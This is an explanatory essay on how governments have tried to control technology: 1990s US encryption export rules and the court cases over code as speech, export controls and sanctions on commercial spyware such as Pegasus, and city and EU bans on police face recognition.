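At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration later became BIS. The bureau's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the change into effect. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could then export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan for products with "recovery features", meaning a spare key that the authorities could obtain. The government dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after the EFF had broken a 56-bit key. By then the concession was less useful than it looked, and within a year 128-bit encryption was the standard for online commerce.

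### The Clipper chip

The idea of a spare key predated 1996. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip that would encrypt telephone calls with a strong but secret algorithm designed by the NSA. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between the Treasury and a Commerce Department agency so that neither could listen in alone. Each call would carry an extra block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, identifying the keys police needed. An officer with legal authority could then ask both agencies for their halves.

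Clipper was voluntary, but officials planned to buy so many of the phones that the rest of the market would follow. Only two of the 320 comments that the Commerce Department received were favourable, and in a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed it. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys.

Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption while keeping the police from decrypting calls. A receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the access field looked valid, but it checked this with a 16-bit checksum. A random forgery would therefore pass about once in 65,536 tries, and a computer could produce a working forgery within about an hour. Few people had wanted to buy the chip even before Blaze's 1994 paper, which ended the chip's prospects.

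Over the next few years, officials proposed versions in which private companies would hold the keys, and offered easier export licences in return. Foreign governments refused to take part, and in 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the idea.

### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It let people encrypt their email and files on ordinary computers. People uploaded it only to sites in the United States, but foreigners could reach those sites, and copies soon spread abroad. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years for possible export violations and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

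The investigation recovered no copies, but it may have discouraged other people from publishing. In a later lawsuit, one witness said the State Department had found that he broke the rules by posting an encryption program, and Peter Junger, a law professor, said he had withheld his own work for fear of the same finding.

In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. Officials answered that he could export the book freely but needed a licence for the disk. The distinction had some basis, because somebody has to type or scan a printed program and correct the errors before it will run. But only one person has to do this, and everyone else can copy the result.

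In 1997 Zimmermann's company took advantage of this by printing the source code of a new version of PGP as a set of books, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and sending them to Europe. Volunteers there scanned thousands of pages and put a working program on the internet. The Commerce Department had reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan, but the books had left the country legally.

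### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the export rules were absurd and wrote a program partly to prove it. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short fingerprint that programmers use to check for errors. Bernstein's program, Snuffle, could turn a suitable hash function into an encryption system. The code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own. The State Department still told him he needed a licence to publish the code, his academic paper and a set of instructions in English. It dropped the requirement for the paper in 1995, after he had sued.

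Bernstein relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as economists use graphs. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly, but the majority rejected the idea that "one drop" of such functionality cancels all protection for speech.

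They objected above all to the licence. American courts call a requirement for official permission to publish a "prior restraint", and they distrust it even more than punishment after publication. Commerce officials could refuse any export that they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline if they referred the case to the president. No court could review a refusal.

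The ruling left much open. The majority wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Congress might have satisfied the majority with a licensing law that had firm deadlines, clear criteria and appeals to a judge. The government had also not argued that publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger, one of the few grounds on which courts allow a prior restraint. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson said that nearly everyone who wants encryption code wants to hide messages, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He thought Bernstein might still have a good claim about his own academic work.

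EFF, which backed the lawsuit, fairly summarises the Ninth Circuit's May 1999 opinion as finding source code to be protected speech and the regulations unconstitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that, a few months later, the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too strict, but his case ended in 2003 without a decision on that point because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement. A withdrawn opinion binds no other court, so it is a mistake to cite *Bernstein* as settled law.

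The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Junger, the law professor who had held back his work, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his students. Officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. The appeals court, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

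Junger had not won the right to post his programs, though. The judges said that courts should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. National security can outweigh free speech, but the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". The judges left the trial court to decide whether the encryption controls met that standard under the new rules. Karn's case had also gone back to a lower court, according to a comparison of the three lawsuits by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. No appeals court gave a lasting answer on whether the controls were constitutional.

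Later rulings have mostly given governments room to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code, including object code, can be speech. It still upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked DVD films, because the order targeted the unlocking, not any idea in the code. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the appeals court in Washington reasoned similarly about the same law against breaking digital locks.

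The free-speech argument is therefore strongest for someone who publishes source code so that others can study it. It is weaker for someone who distributes a finished program, since the recipients may never read the code. It is weaker still for someone who runs a program. Nobody thinks that writing a program gives its author a constitutional right to use it to break into a bank. A company that sells access to a program on its own servers need not publish any code, so *Bernstein* and *Junger* would help it very little. It would need another argument, for instance that the program's output is speech. This distinction between publishing code and selling access to a program matters for the US export order of June 2026 on an AI model.

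### Why the rules changed

In September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove most of the controls, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) did so the following January. Companies could sell encryption of any key length to private buyers abroad, usually after a technical review. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post openly available source code on the internet after emailing the bureau a copy or a link. Companies still needed a licence to sell more specialised products to governments, and the embargoes on countries such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea stayed in place.

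Commercial pressure was probably the main reason for this. American companies had to maintain a strong version of each product for customers at home and a weak one for everybody else, and they feared losing the foreign market just as online shopping took off. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Such a wide range suggests a lot of guesswork, and the institute had already joined a brief in the Bernstein case alongside civil-liberties groups. Congress was persuaded anyway, and a bill to free most exports had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, enough to pass it but short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In the text of the new rule, the government addressed companies' fear that the European Union would free its own exporters first, and promised not to leave American ones at a disadvantage.

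The companies' best argument was that foreign firms also supplied encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* that development outside the United States was spreading to more countries. Kehl and colleagues report that the survey counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing such products in nearly 70 countries, and that the products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. If a customer in Frankfurt could buy strong encryption from a German firm, refusing an American firm a licence lost it a sale without protecting anyone. But the number of suppliers is weak evidence of what people used, and most used whatever encryption came with their American browser or operating system.

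The courts' influence is harder to judge. The *Bernstein* ruling came four months before the White House announcement, and officials may well have wanted to avoid a worse defeat. *Junger* came three months after the new rule, so it cannot have caused the change. Officials had also already begun to loosen the controls in 1996 and 1998, largely in negotiation with industry. The lawsuits most likely influenced the exemption for published source code, which gave Bernstein much of what he wanted. The bureau itself said it was adapting to open-source development, in which programmers publish their code for others to use and improve.

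### Can a government ban code?

US controls on encryption worked for years against large software companies. Microsoft, Apple and Lotus, a maker of office software, had offices, shareholders and a great deal to lose, so they obeyed. They removed encryption from the products they sold abroad or sold versions that the NSA could break. People who say that governments cannot ban code usually have PGP in mind. They are right about that program, because no prosecutor could get it back once it was on thousands of computers in dozens of countries, but their claim does not describe the whole period.

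In 1996, Lotus compromised by using 64-bit keys in the foreign edition of its Notes program but sending 24 of those bits with each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to guess only 40 bits, while any other eavesdropper had to guess all 64.

The controls also affected Americans, whom they did not formally cover, because some companies could not afford to maintain two versions and sold the weak one at home as well. Anybody abroad who cared enough could install PGP, but most people never change their computer's settings. A government that wanted to read a large share of the world's ordinary messages for a few more years could count this as a success. The Economic Strategy Institute concluded that the controls had made no discernible difference to national security. But the NSA does not publish what it reads, so it is hard to see how an outside institute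 could have detected a difference.

The government never tried to stop Americans from using strong encryption at home, so it is unclear whether it could have. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended against any law banning such use. It expected people to find many technical ways round a ban, and lawyers to challenge it on free-speech grounds. Officials preferred to control exports, where they already had the legal power and could put pressure on a fairly small number of companies. They later also used export lists to control software for breaking into phones and computers.

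Some of the harm from the export controls came much later. To open a secure connection, a web browser and a server first agree on an encryption method. Software from the 1990s often included a weaker "export-grade" method for foreign customers, and many engineers never removed it. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker could intercept and alter the opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit export-grade key, which a faulty browser would accept. Keys of this type need to be much longer than those described earlier, because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. By 2015 the factoring took hours, and the attacker could then steal passwords.

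Logjam, a similar attack on the method that Diffie and Hellman had invented, followed two months later. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do the slow part of the calculation once and reuse it to break many connections. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, did the calculation for the most common prime and found that it exposed 80% of the servers that still supported this export-grade method. Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of the policy of separate domestic and export versions. This slightly overstates the policy's role, since engineers had had 15 years to delete the weak methods. But servers would not have had those methods without the export rules, and they still offered them long after stronger encryption stopped requiring a licence.

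## Spyware: controlling the sale of surveillance software

In the 1990s the US government used export control lists to try to stop encryption software from spreading abroad. Since 2013 it and other exporting countries have used similar lists to control spyware, which secretly collects information from somebody's phone or computer. Private companies sell the most powerful spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can copy a phone's messages and photographs, track its location and switch on its microphone, sometimes without the owner tapping on anything. Encrypting messages doesn't protect them from spyware, because the phone has to decrypt them for its owner to read.

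Most spyware rules restrict who may sell it and to whom. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or related phone-searching tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. Many of the governments that would have to adopt a ban are therefore customers.

### A club of exporters

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is an agreement among 42 countries that export arms and dual-use goods. Each member promises to control the items on shared lists, but no court can enforce that promise. According to the Arrangement, each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and any change to the lists needs every member's consent. Russia is a member, so it can veto changes. China and Israel are not members, though Israel draws on the lists for its own rules.

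During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Egyptian protesters found an offer for the spyware FinFisher in the files of the state security service, and reporters found a French company's internet-monitoring equipment in Libya. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance technology to its export control list, one at Britain's suggestion and one at France's.

The French entry covers systems that monitor internet traffic across a network. It caused little argument because it is narrow, applying only to products that perform every function on a list. American officials later expected it to cover few products, according to *Export controls on cybersecurity items revised*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The British entry, on "intrusion software", was much broader and took eight years to become American law.

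### Defining intrusion software

Under the 2013 text, software is intrusion software if somebody specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also do at least one of two things:

1. extract data from the device, or change data on it;
2. change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

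The members controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They also controlled the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. For Pegasus, the control would apply to the server that a police officer uses to send the program to a victim's phone and read the data it returns. The program on the phone would not be controlled.

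There was a good reason not to require an export licence for the spyware itself. A journalist whose phone is infected carries the program across a border whenever she travels, and she may want to send a copy to a foreign laboratory to learn who is spying on her. If a licence were required, she would be breaking export law.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...*, supported the aim of protecting dissidents but thought the definition far too broad. Many legitimate programs change the normal path of other programs. Microsoft's Detours library does this so engineers can monitor, debug and repair software, and BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself in Windows the same way. The Wassenaar text exempted a few types of tool by name, including debuggers, but security companies use many others.

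Detours is a debatable example because the definition also requires that software be designed to evade detection or defeat protections, and Detours is not designed for that. The objection is stronger for penetration-testing tools, which companies use to find weak points by attacking their own networks. A realistic test has to get past the defences, so the attack code in these tools can meet the whole definition. Whether using the code is a test or a crime depends on whether the computer's owner agreed, which can't be determined from the code.

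Export lists usually describe what an item can do but not how its owner intends to use it. This works fairly well for uranium, because few civilian users need it enriched to 90%. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) argued that this approach fails for software.

Bratus and colleagues suggested controlling "exfiltration" instead, meaning the secret transmission of data from a device. Katie Moussouris, then at the security company HackerOne, similarly told Threatpost that the members wanted to regulate products like FinFisher but had described how such products get into a device, when the harm comes from the data they take out.

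Their proposal would have spared most security research, and it matches what people fear from spyware more closely. But it would not have removed the problem of intent. Under the proposed definition, software that transmits data it did not create is acceptable if the data's creator or the device's user has given informed permission. The same tracking program could therefore be legal on one phone and controlled on another, depending on whether the owner had agreed to it. An export official, who sees the program before anyone installs it, would still have to guess whether it would be used with permission.

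### The American draft of 2015

The European Union adopted the 2013 changes in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). The American draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), caused a backlash that had no equivalent in Europe. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS said the controls included penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It would normally refuse a licence for anything with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence. Applicants might also have to hand over source code on request.

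Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Google's engineers work in many countries and discuss flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems and face to face. Under the deemed-export rule, even talking to a foreign colleague inside the United States could require a licence. BIS had said that information about a flaw and its causes would stay free of controls, but Google's lawyers doubted it. They wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer.

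Companies routinely predict disaster when a regulator asks for comments, so these forecasts deserve some suspicion. But according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, Hewlett-Packard's Zero-Day Initiative had already stopped sponsoring a contest in Tokyo where researchers break into devices for prizes, because it feared legal trouble under Japan's version of the controls. Manufacturers use such contests to find and fix flaws.

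BIS received almost 300 comments and gave up on the draft. Part of the problem was in the international text, so American diplomats had to ask the other members to change it. Their first attempt failed at a December 2016 meeting, as Defense Daily reported in *U.S. Unsuccessful In Renegotiating Wassenaar International Intrusion Software Export Controls*. They succeeded in December 2017.

### What the members changed

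The new text replaced "operation" and "communication with" by "command and control", a narrower phrase for directing spyware on someone else's device. It also exempted products that only provide basic software updates, if the system's owner or administrator authorises them. The change that mattered most to researchers removed the licence requirement for technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed this as a fix for the most serious fault in the old wording.

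Under the definition BIS later adopted, vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed. A researcher in Texas can therefore email a description of an iPhone flaw to a foreign engineer who will help repair it, but she may need a licence to send the same description to a foreign spyware company. The exemption works because it depends on the recipient and the purpose, which the original drafters had tried to leave out.

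The American rule went further in the same direction. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put the items on the control list and then created an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send them to most of the world without a licence. The exception has several limits:

- It does not apply to embargoed countries.
- It generally does not apply to government buyers in a long list of countries that includes China, Russia and Israel.
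- In China, Russia and some other countries it also excludes most private buyers, though not banks, insurers, hospitals or American subsidiaries.
- It never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

BIS expected 170 extra licence applications a year, with paperwork costing $2,520 in total. It based 120 of them on 2020 shipping records and estimated the other 50 from general trade figures, because it had no records for products it had never controlled. Google alone had expected to file thousands of applications under the draft rule. Both figures are forecasts, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much of the licensing burden the exceptions removed.

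The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members had agreed on it. Some of its boundaries are still vague. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) ask whether a program that scans for flaws would qualify for the general exemption for software that users need for maintenance, checking or repair. Published software is outside the American rules, as published encryption code has largely been since 2000, so anyone abroad can download free attack tools. The controls are most likely to work on governments that want a working system with training and technical support, because they still have to buy one.

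### Rules about buyers and sellers

Later measures mostly regulate the people who trade in spyware rather than the code itself. EU Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. Under its catch-all clause, an exporter needs a licence even for an item on no control list if national officials have told the exporter that the item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter learns this from its own checks, it must tell the officials, who decide whether to require a licence.

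The clause avoids the drafting problem of 2013, but it depends on what officials and exporters know, and a company has little reason to look hard for facts that would prevent a sale. National governments decide which exports to license, and in November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greek officials licensed the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar, as the Greek government later admitted. The regulation does not restrict how police forces inside the EU use spyware.

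That same month the United States put NSO and a second Israeli company, Candiru, on the Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) describes a presumption of denial, meaning that applications for licenses to export to them would normally be refused. The listing largely cut them off from American computers, software and technical knowledge, but it did not forbid anyone to buy Pegasus.

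President Biden's Executive Order 14093, issued in March 2023, bars US agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments or people. Agencies may still buy products that they judge to pose neither risk.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together. About two dozen governments have endorsed its voluntary code of practice of April 2025. The code recommends that they control exports, supervise their own agencies and consider a supplier's record before buying, but it treats some uses of spyware as legitimate. The signatories include Greece and Italy, where journalists have found spyware on their phones, but not Israel.

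### What happened to the companies

Governments have rarely refused applications to export surveillance technology, at least where refusals have been counted. In 2017 the Dutch news site De Correspondent asked EU governments about such exports since 2014. Those that answered had approved 317 applications and refused 14, about 4%. That figure leaves out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal, and companies that exported without applying.

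Individual companies have fared very differently:

| Company | What governments did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team (Italy) | Italy withdrew its general export licence in 2016 | It became Memento Labs in 2019, and researchers identified its new spyware in 2025 |
| FinFisher (Germany) | Prosecutors investigated exports without a licence | It went bankrupt in 2022, and four former managers faced charges in 2023 |
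| Candiru (Israel) | US Entity List, 2021 | It had already gone through five company names between 2014 and 2020 |
| Intellexa (several countries) | US Entity List, 2023; US financial sanctions, 2024 | Researchers still found its Predator spyware in use in 2025 |
| Sandvine (Canada) | US Entity List, February 2024 | It left or promised to leave 56 countries, and the US removed it that October |

Sandvine is the clearest success. It had an ordinary business selling network equipment to protect, and it could get off the list by dropping certain customers. Intellexa, by contrast, had little business besides spyware and was a group of firms in several countries. Renaming a company is also easy, and Candiru did it more than once before any sanctions.

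NSO lost most of its value. Investors valued it at about $1 billion in 2019, and in 2025 a group led by the American film producer Robert Simonds bought control for tens of millions of dollars. NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, according to evidence in a lawsuit. The Entity Listing was only one cause. A group of newspapers published a long investigation of Pegasus in July 2021, and that November Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. WhatsApp and Apple also sued NSO, which added to its costs.

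NSO's spending on lobbying suggests that the listing hurt the company. In *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) counts at least $7.6 million in US lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, much of it paid to get the restrictions reversed. NSO was losing money, so it is unlikely to have spent this much to escape a penalty that was only symbolic.

The WhatsApp lawsuit may hurt NSO more than the listing. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. The judge found the punitive damages excessive and limited them to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. But she barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. WhatsApp could bring the case because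 its engineers had detected the attacks on about 1,400 users. The spyware trade has no closer equivalent to official inspection than this kind of detection by technology companies and university laboratories.

The industry as a whole has not visibly shrunk. In 2024 the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, listed 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries, including 49 vendors. Its 2025 list had 561 in 46 countries, and the number of American investors rose from 11 to 31. Some of the increase comes from older firms that the researchers added as they discovered them. It is hard to know how large the trade would have grown without the rules.

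### Where the rules stand in 2026

The American measures still exist, but the government has become less interested in using them. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, cites an unnamed official who said each had shown that they had taken steps to separate from the group. The Treasury gave no explanation. MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* quotes a researcher at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, asking when their involvement had ended and what they did now. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, stayed on the sanctions list.

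NSO was still on the Entity List in March 2026, when Panagiotopoulos described its campaign to be removed. Its new chairman, David Friedman, was President Trump's first ambassador to Israel and has promised to recruit American police forces as customers. As of June, the government had not added anyone to the list since the previous October, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. In September, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to add Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire company, according to Techdirt.

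Meanwhile, the government has started buying spyware. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract in September 2024 for Graphite, made by the Israeli company Paragon. Officials stopped work on the contract the next month and reactivated it in August 2025, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. Paragon now belongs to REDLattice, an American company. American ownership may help a product pass the executive order's security test without changing what the product can do to a phone.

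Senator Gary Peters complained in July that ICE has confirmed it has Graphite but will not tell Congress whether it has used the spyware inside the country or who may be targeted (EIN Presswire, *Peters Demands ICE Explain Purchase and Use of Powerful Spyware*). In June he had proposed forbidding the Department of Homeland Security to use such spyware on US citizens, but every Republican voted against the proposal. In an August memorandum, the president told officials to set up a programme in which approved American companies run surveillance operations against foreign criminal groups under federal supervision, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's $94.7M blockchain surveillance deal challenged*.

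The catch-all clause still applies in Europe, and the EU's updated control list came into force in November 2025. The update added controls on quantum and chipmaking technology that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The EU bypassed the veto by acting alone, but its rules bind only its own exporters.

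### The call for a moratorium

In 2019 David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, called for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of private surveillance technology until governments adopted human rights safeguards. More than 150 campaign groups and experts repeated the demand after the Pegasus investigation of 2021. They argue that licensing has failed because the governments that approve sales often want the product themselves or want good relations with the buyer. Secrecy also keeps most victims from learning that they have grounds for complaint. Some groups want a permanent ban on the most invasive tools.

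Governments that buy spyware reply that ordinary wiretaps yield nothing because suspects use encrypted messaging. Matt Blaze, who found the flaw in the Clipper chip, and three colleagues gave this argument some support in 2014. They argued that police with a warrant should exploit existing flaws in a suspect's device rather than rely on a built-in back door, which would weaken everyone's device. A moratorium on private sales would also deprive smaller countries of spyware, while the largest intelligence agencies could still use tools they build themselves.

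The reply justifies some hacking by police, but not the present trade in spyware. Blaze and his colleagues assumed that police would get a warrant from a court, and they wanted police to report the flaws they found to the manufacturer. A spyware company needs those flaws to stay unfixed on everyone's phone for as long as possible. Governments could meet the need for wiretaps with far fewer sellers and stricter conditions. A European Parliament inquiry recommended roughly this in 2023 instead of a complete ban.

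A moratorium on exports is more feasible than the trade's secrecy suggests. Of the 74 governments in Carnegie's count, 56 had bought from firms based in Israel or connected with it, so Israel alone could remove much of the supply. It reportedly cut its list of approved countries from 102 to 37, which shows that it can act quickly under pressure. But it has little wish to go further, because spyware sales have helped it win diplomatic friends. In April 2022, Costa Rica became the first government to endorse a moratorium, and none of the large exporters has followed.

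## Face recognition: banning a use and leaving the technology

Unlike the export rules on spyware, laws on face recognition mostly restrict what the police or other users may do with the software. The software compares a photograph, perhaps from a shop's security camera, with a database that can hold millions of faces and returns the closest matches. An officer then decides whether any of them is the suspect. Live face recognition runs the same search on everyone who walks past a camera.

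### City bans in the United States

San Francisco passed the first American city ban in May 2019. As MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in* explains, the ban applied to the city's own departments, including the police. Companies in San Francisco could still develop the software, and state and federal agents could use it. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by American criminal defence lawyers, notes that people can sue over violations. Three local governments with surveillance ordinances also let courts exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking the rules.

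Other cities followed quickly. A 2019 federal study had found the software less accurate on people of colour, and the murder of George Floyd in May 2020 turned public anger on the police. Austin, Texas, passed its ban that June, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. In September, Portland, Oregon, became the first city to cover private businesses too, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills, Cities and States Take up*. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in the next two years. In 2024, a trade group counted 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont.

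By then some legislators had changed their minds. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Reuters, 2022) reports that Virginia dropped its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, and cites rising crime and lobbying by the software's developers. The new law still forbade live surveillance and the use of a match as probable cause for a warrant. The former delegate behind the original ban told Reuters that companies wanted a model for defeating bans elsewhere. New Orleans and Vermont also loosened their rules.

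In 2019, California temporarily banned face recognition in police body cameras. The ban lapsed at the start of 2023. One of its sponsors then proposed a bill to permit some police use of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

Still, Reuters counted about two dozen state and local laws passed between 2019 and 2021 that restricted face recognition, and it reported rollbacks in only three places. Most of the bans remain law, though they may not always be followed.

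### Asking the police next door

A ban on police running face recognition searches may not stop them from using the results of someone else's search. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found that police in Boston, Northampton and Easthampton, all in Massachusetts, could still receive matches from other agencies. EFF, the digital-rights group, recommends banning both the searches and the use of their results, because otherwise city employees "could just ask others" to do the search.

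Austin's council had done this with a resolution that covered "information obtained" from face recognition and allowed an exception for imminent danger only with the city manager's approval. MacMillan (2024) reported in the *Washington Post* that Austin officers nevertheless received at least 13 results from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. The officers had asked by email at least six times, and in at least seven other cases Leander sent results without any clear request. Some searches produced suspects, and prosecutors charged one man with aggravated assault after an officer replied "That's him!" to a set of photographs.

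In San Francisco, police asked outside agencies to run at least five searches and got no matches. A police spokesman admitted that the requests broke the ordinance, but the city imposed no penalty. A former district attorney said officers also circulated pictures of suspects to neighbouring forces, which might run a search without being asked. The police called this claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

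These numbers are small. According to a Georgetown report cited by the ABA Journal, face recognition led to nearly 3,000 arrests in New York over five and a half years, or about 545 a year. Austin has roughly an eighth of New York's population, so the same rate there would produce nearly 70 arrests a year. The *Post* found 13 results in more than three years. That figure is a minimum, but the ban probably still prevented a lot of searches, even though officers broke it a few times a year.

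Nobody knows how many other searches took place. Police treat a match as a lead, not as evidence, and rarely mention it in their reports. Prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. The agency that runs a search can keep a log, but the city with the ban usually has no power to inspect another city's logs. San Francisco's five cases became public because its police had to report each year on their surveillance technology.

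### New Orleans and the private cameras

New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in July 2022. The revised ordinance allowed it in some investigations but not as a "surveillance tool", according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group. That year Project NOLA, a charity run by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, added live face recognition to its cameras.

The charity's network has more than 5,000 cameras on private property, about 200 of which can recognise faces, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an NPR report. The face-recognition cameras scan for about 250 people. Lagarde told WDSU, a local television station, in *Face Value* that "we only scan for people who have felony warrants". But NPR reported that he also tracks some people on his own initiative because they appear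 to be involved in serious crime.

Police received the charity's alerts for about two years, and the ACLU says the system played a role in dozens of arrests. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, while the *Post* was asking whether they were legal, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). She then asked the city council to loosen the rules, but the council postponed a decision, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In December, Lagarde was still sending the police "unsolicited" tips and running searches for state and federal agencies.

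Lagarde argues that his system is more accountable than a government's because building owners can unplug their cameras. That option isn't open to the people whose faces the cameras scan. Even Kirkpatrick, who would like the city to have its own live system, objects to leaving privacy to a private organisation.

A rule for police also doesn't apply to other private users. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), the head of a New Orleans youth charity writes that a casino's face recognition wrongly linked him to a crime and that the casino passed the information to police.

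### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies and governments across 27 countries. Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright, and its first eight prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists them all. Two concern manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and the other six restrict surveillance or judgements based on personal data:

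- identifying people in public in real time from their faces or other bodily features, for law enforcement;
- building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- inferring traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body;
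- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their personal characteristics;
- scoring people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

Most of these prohibitions cover selling a system as well as using it. The ban on real-time identification covers only use, so a European company can develop and sell live face recognition.

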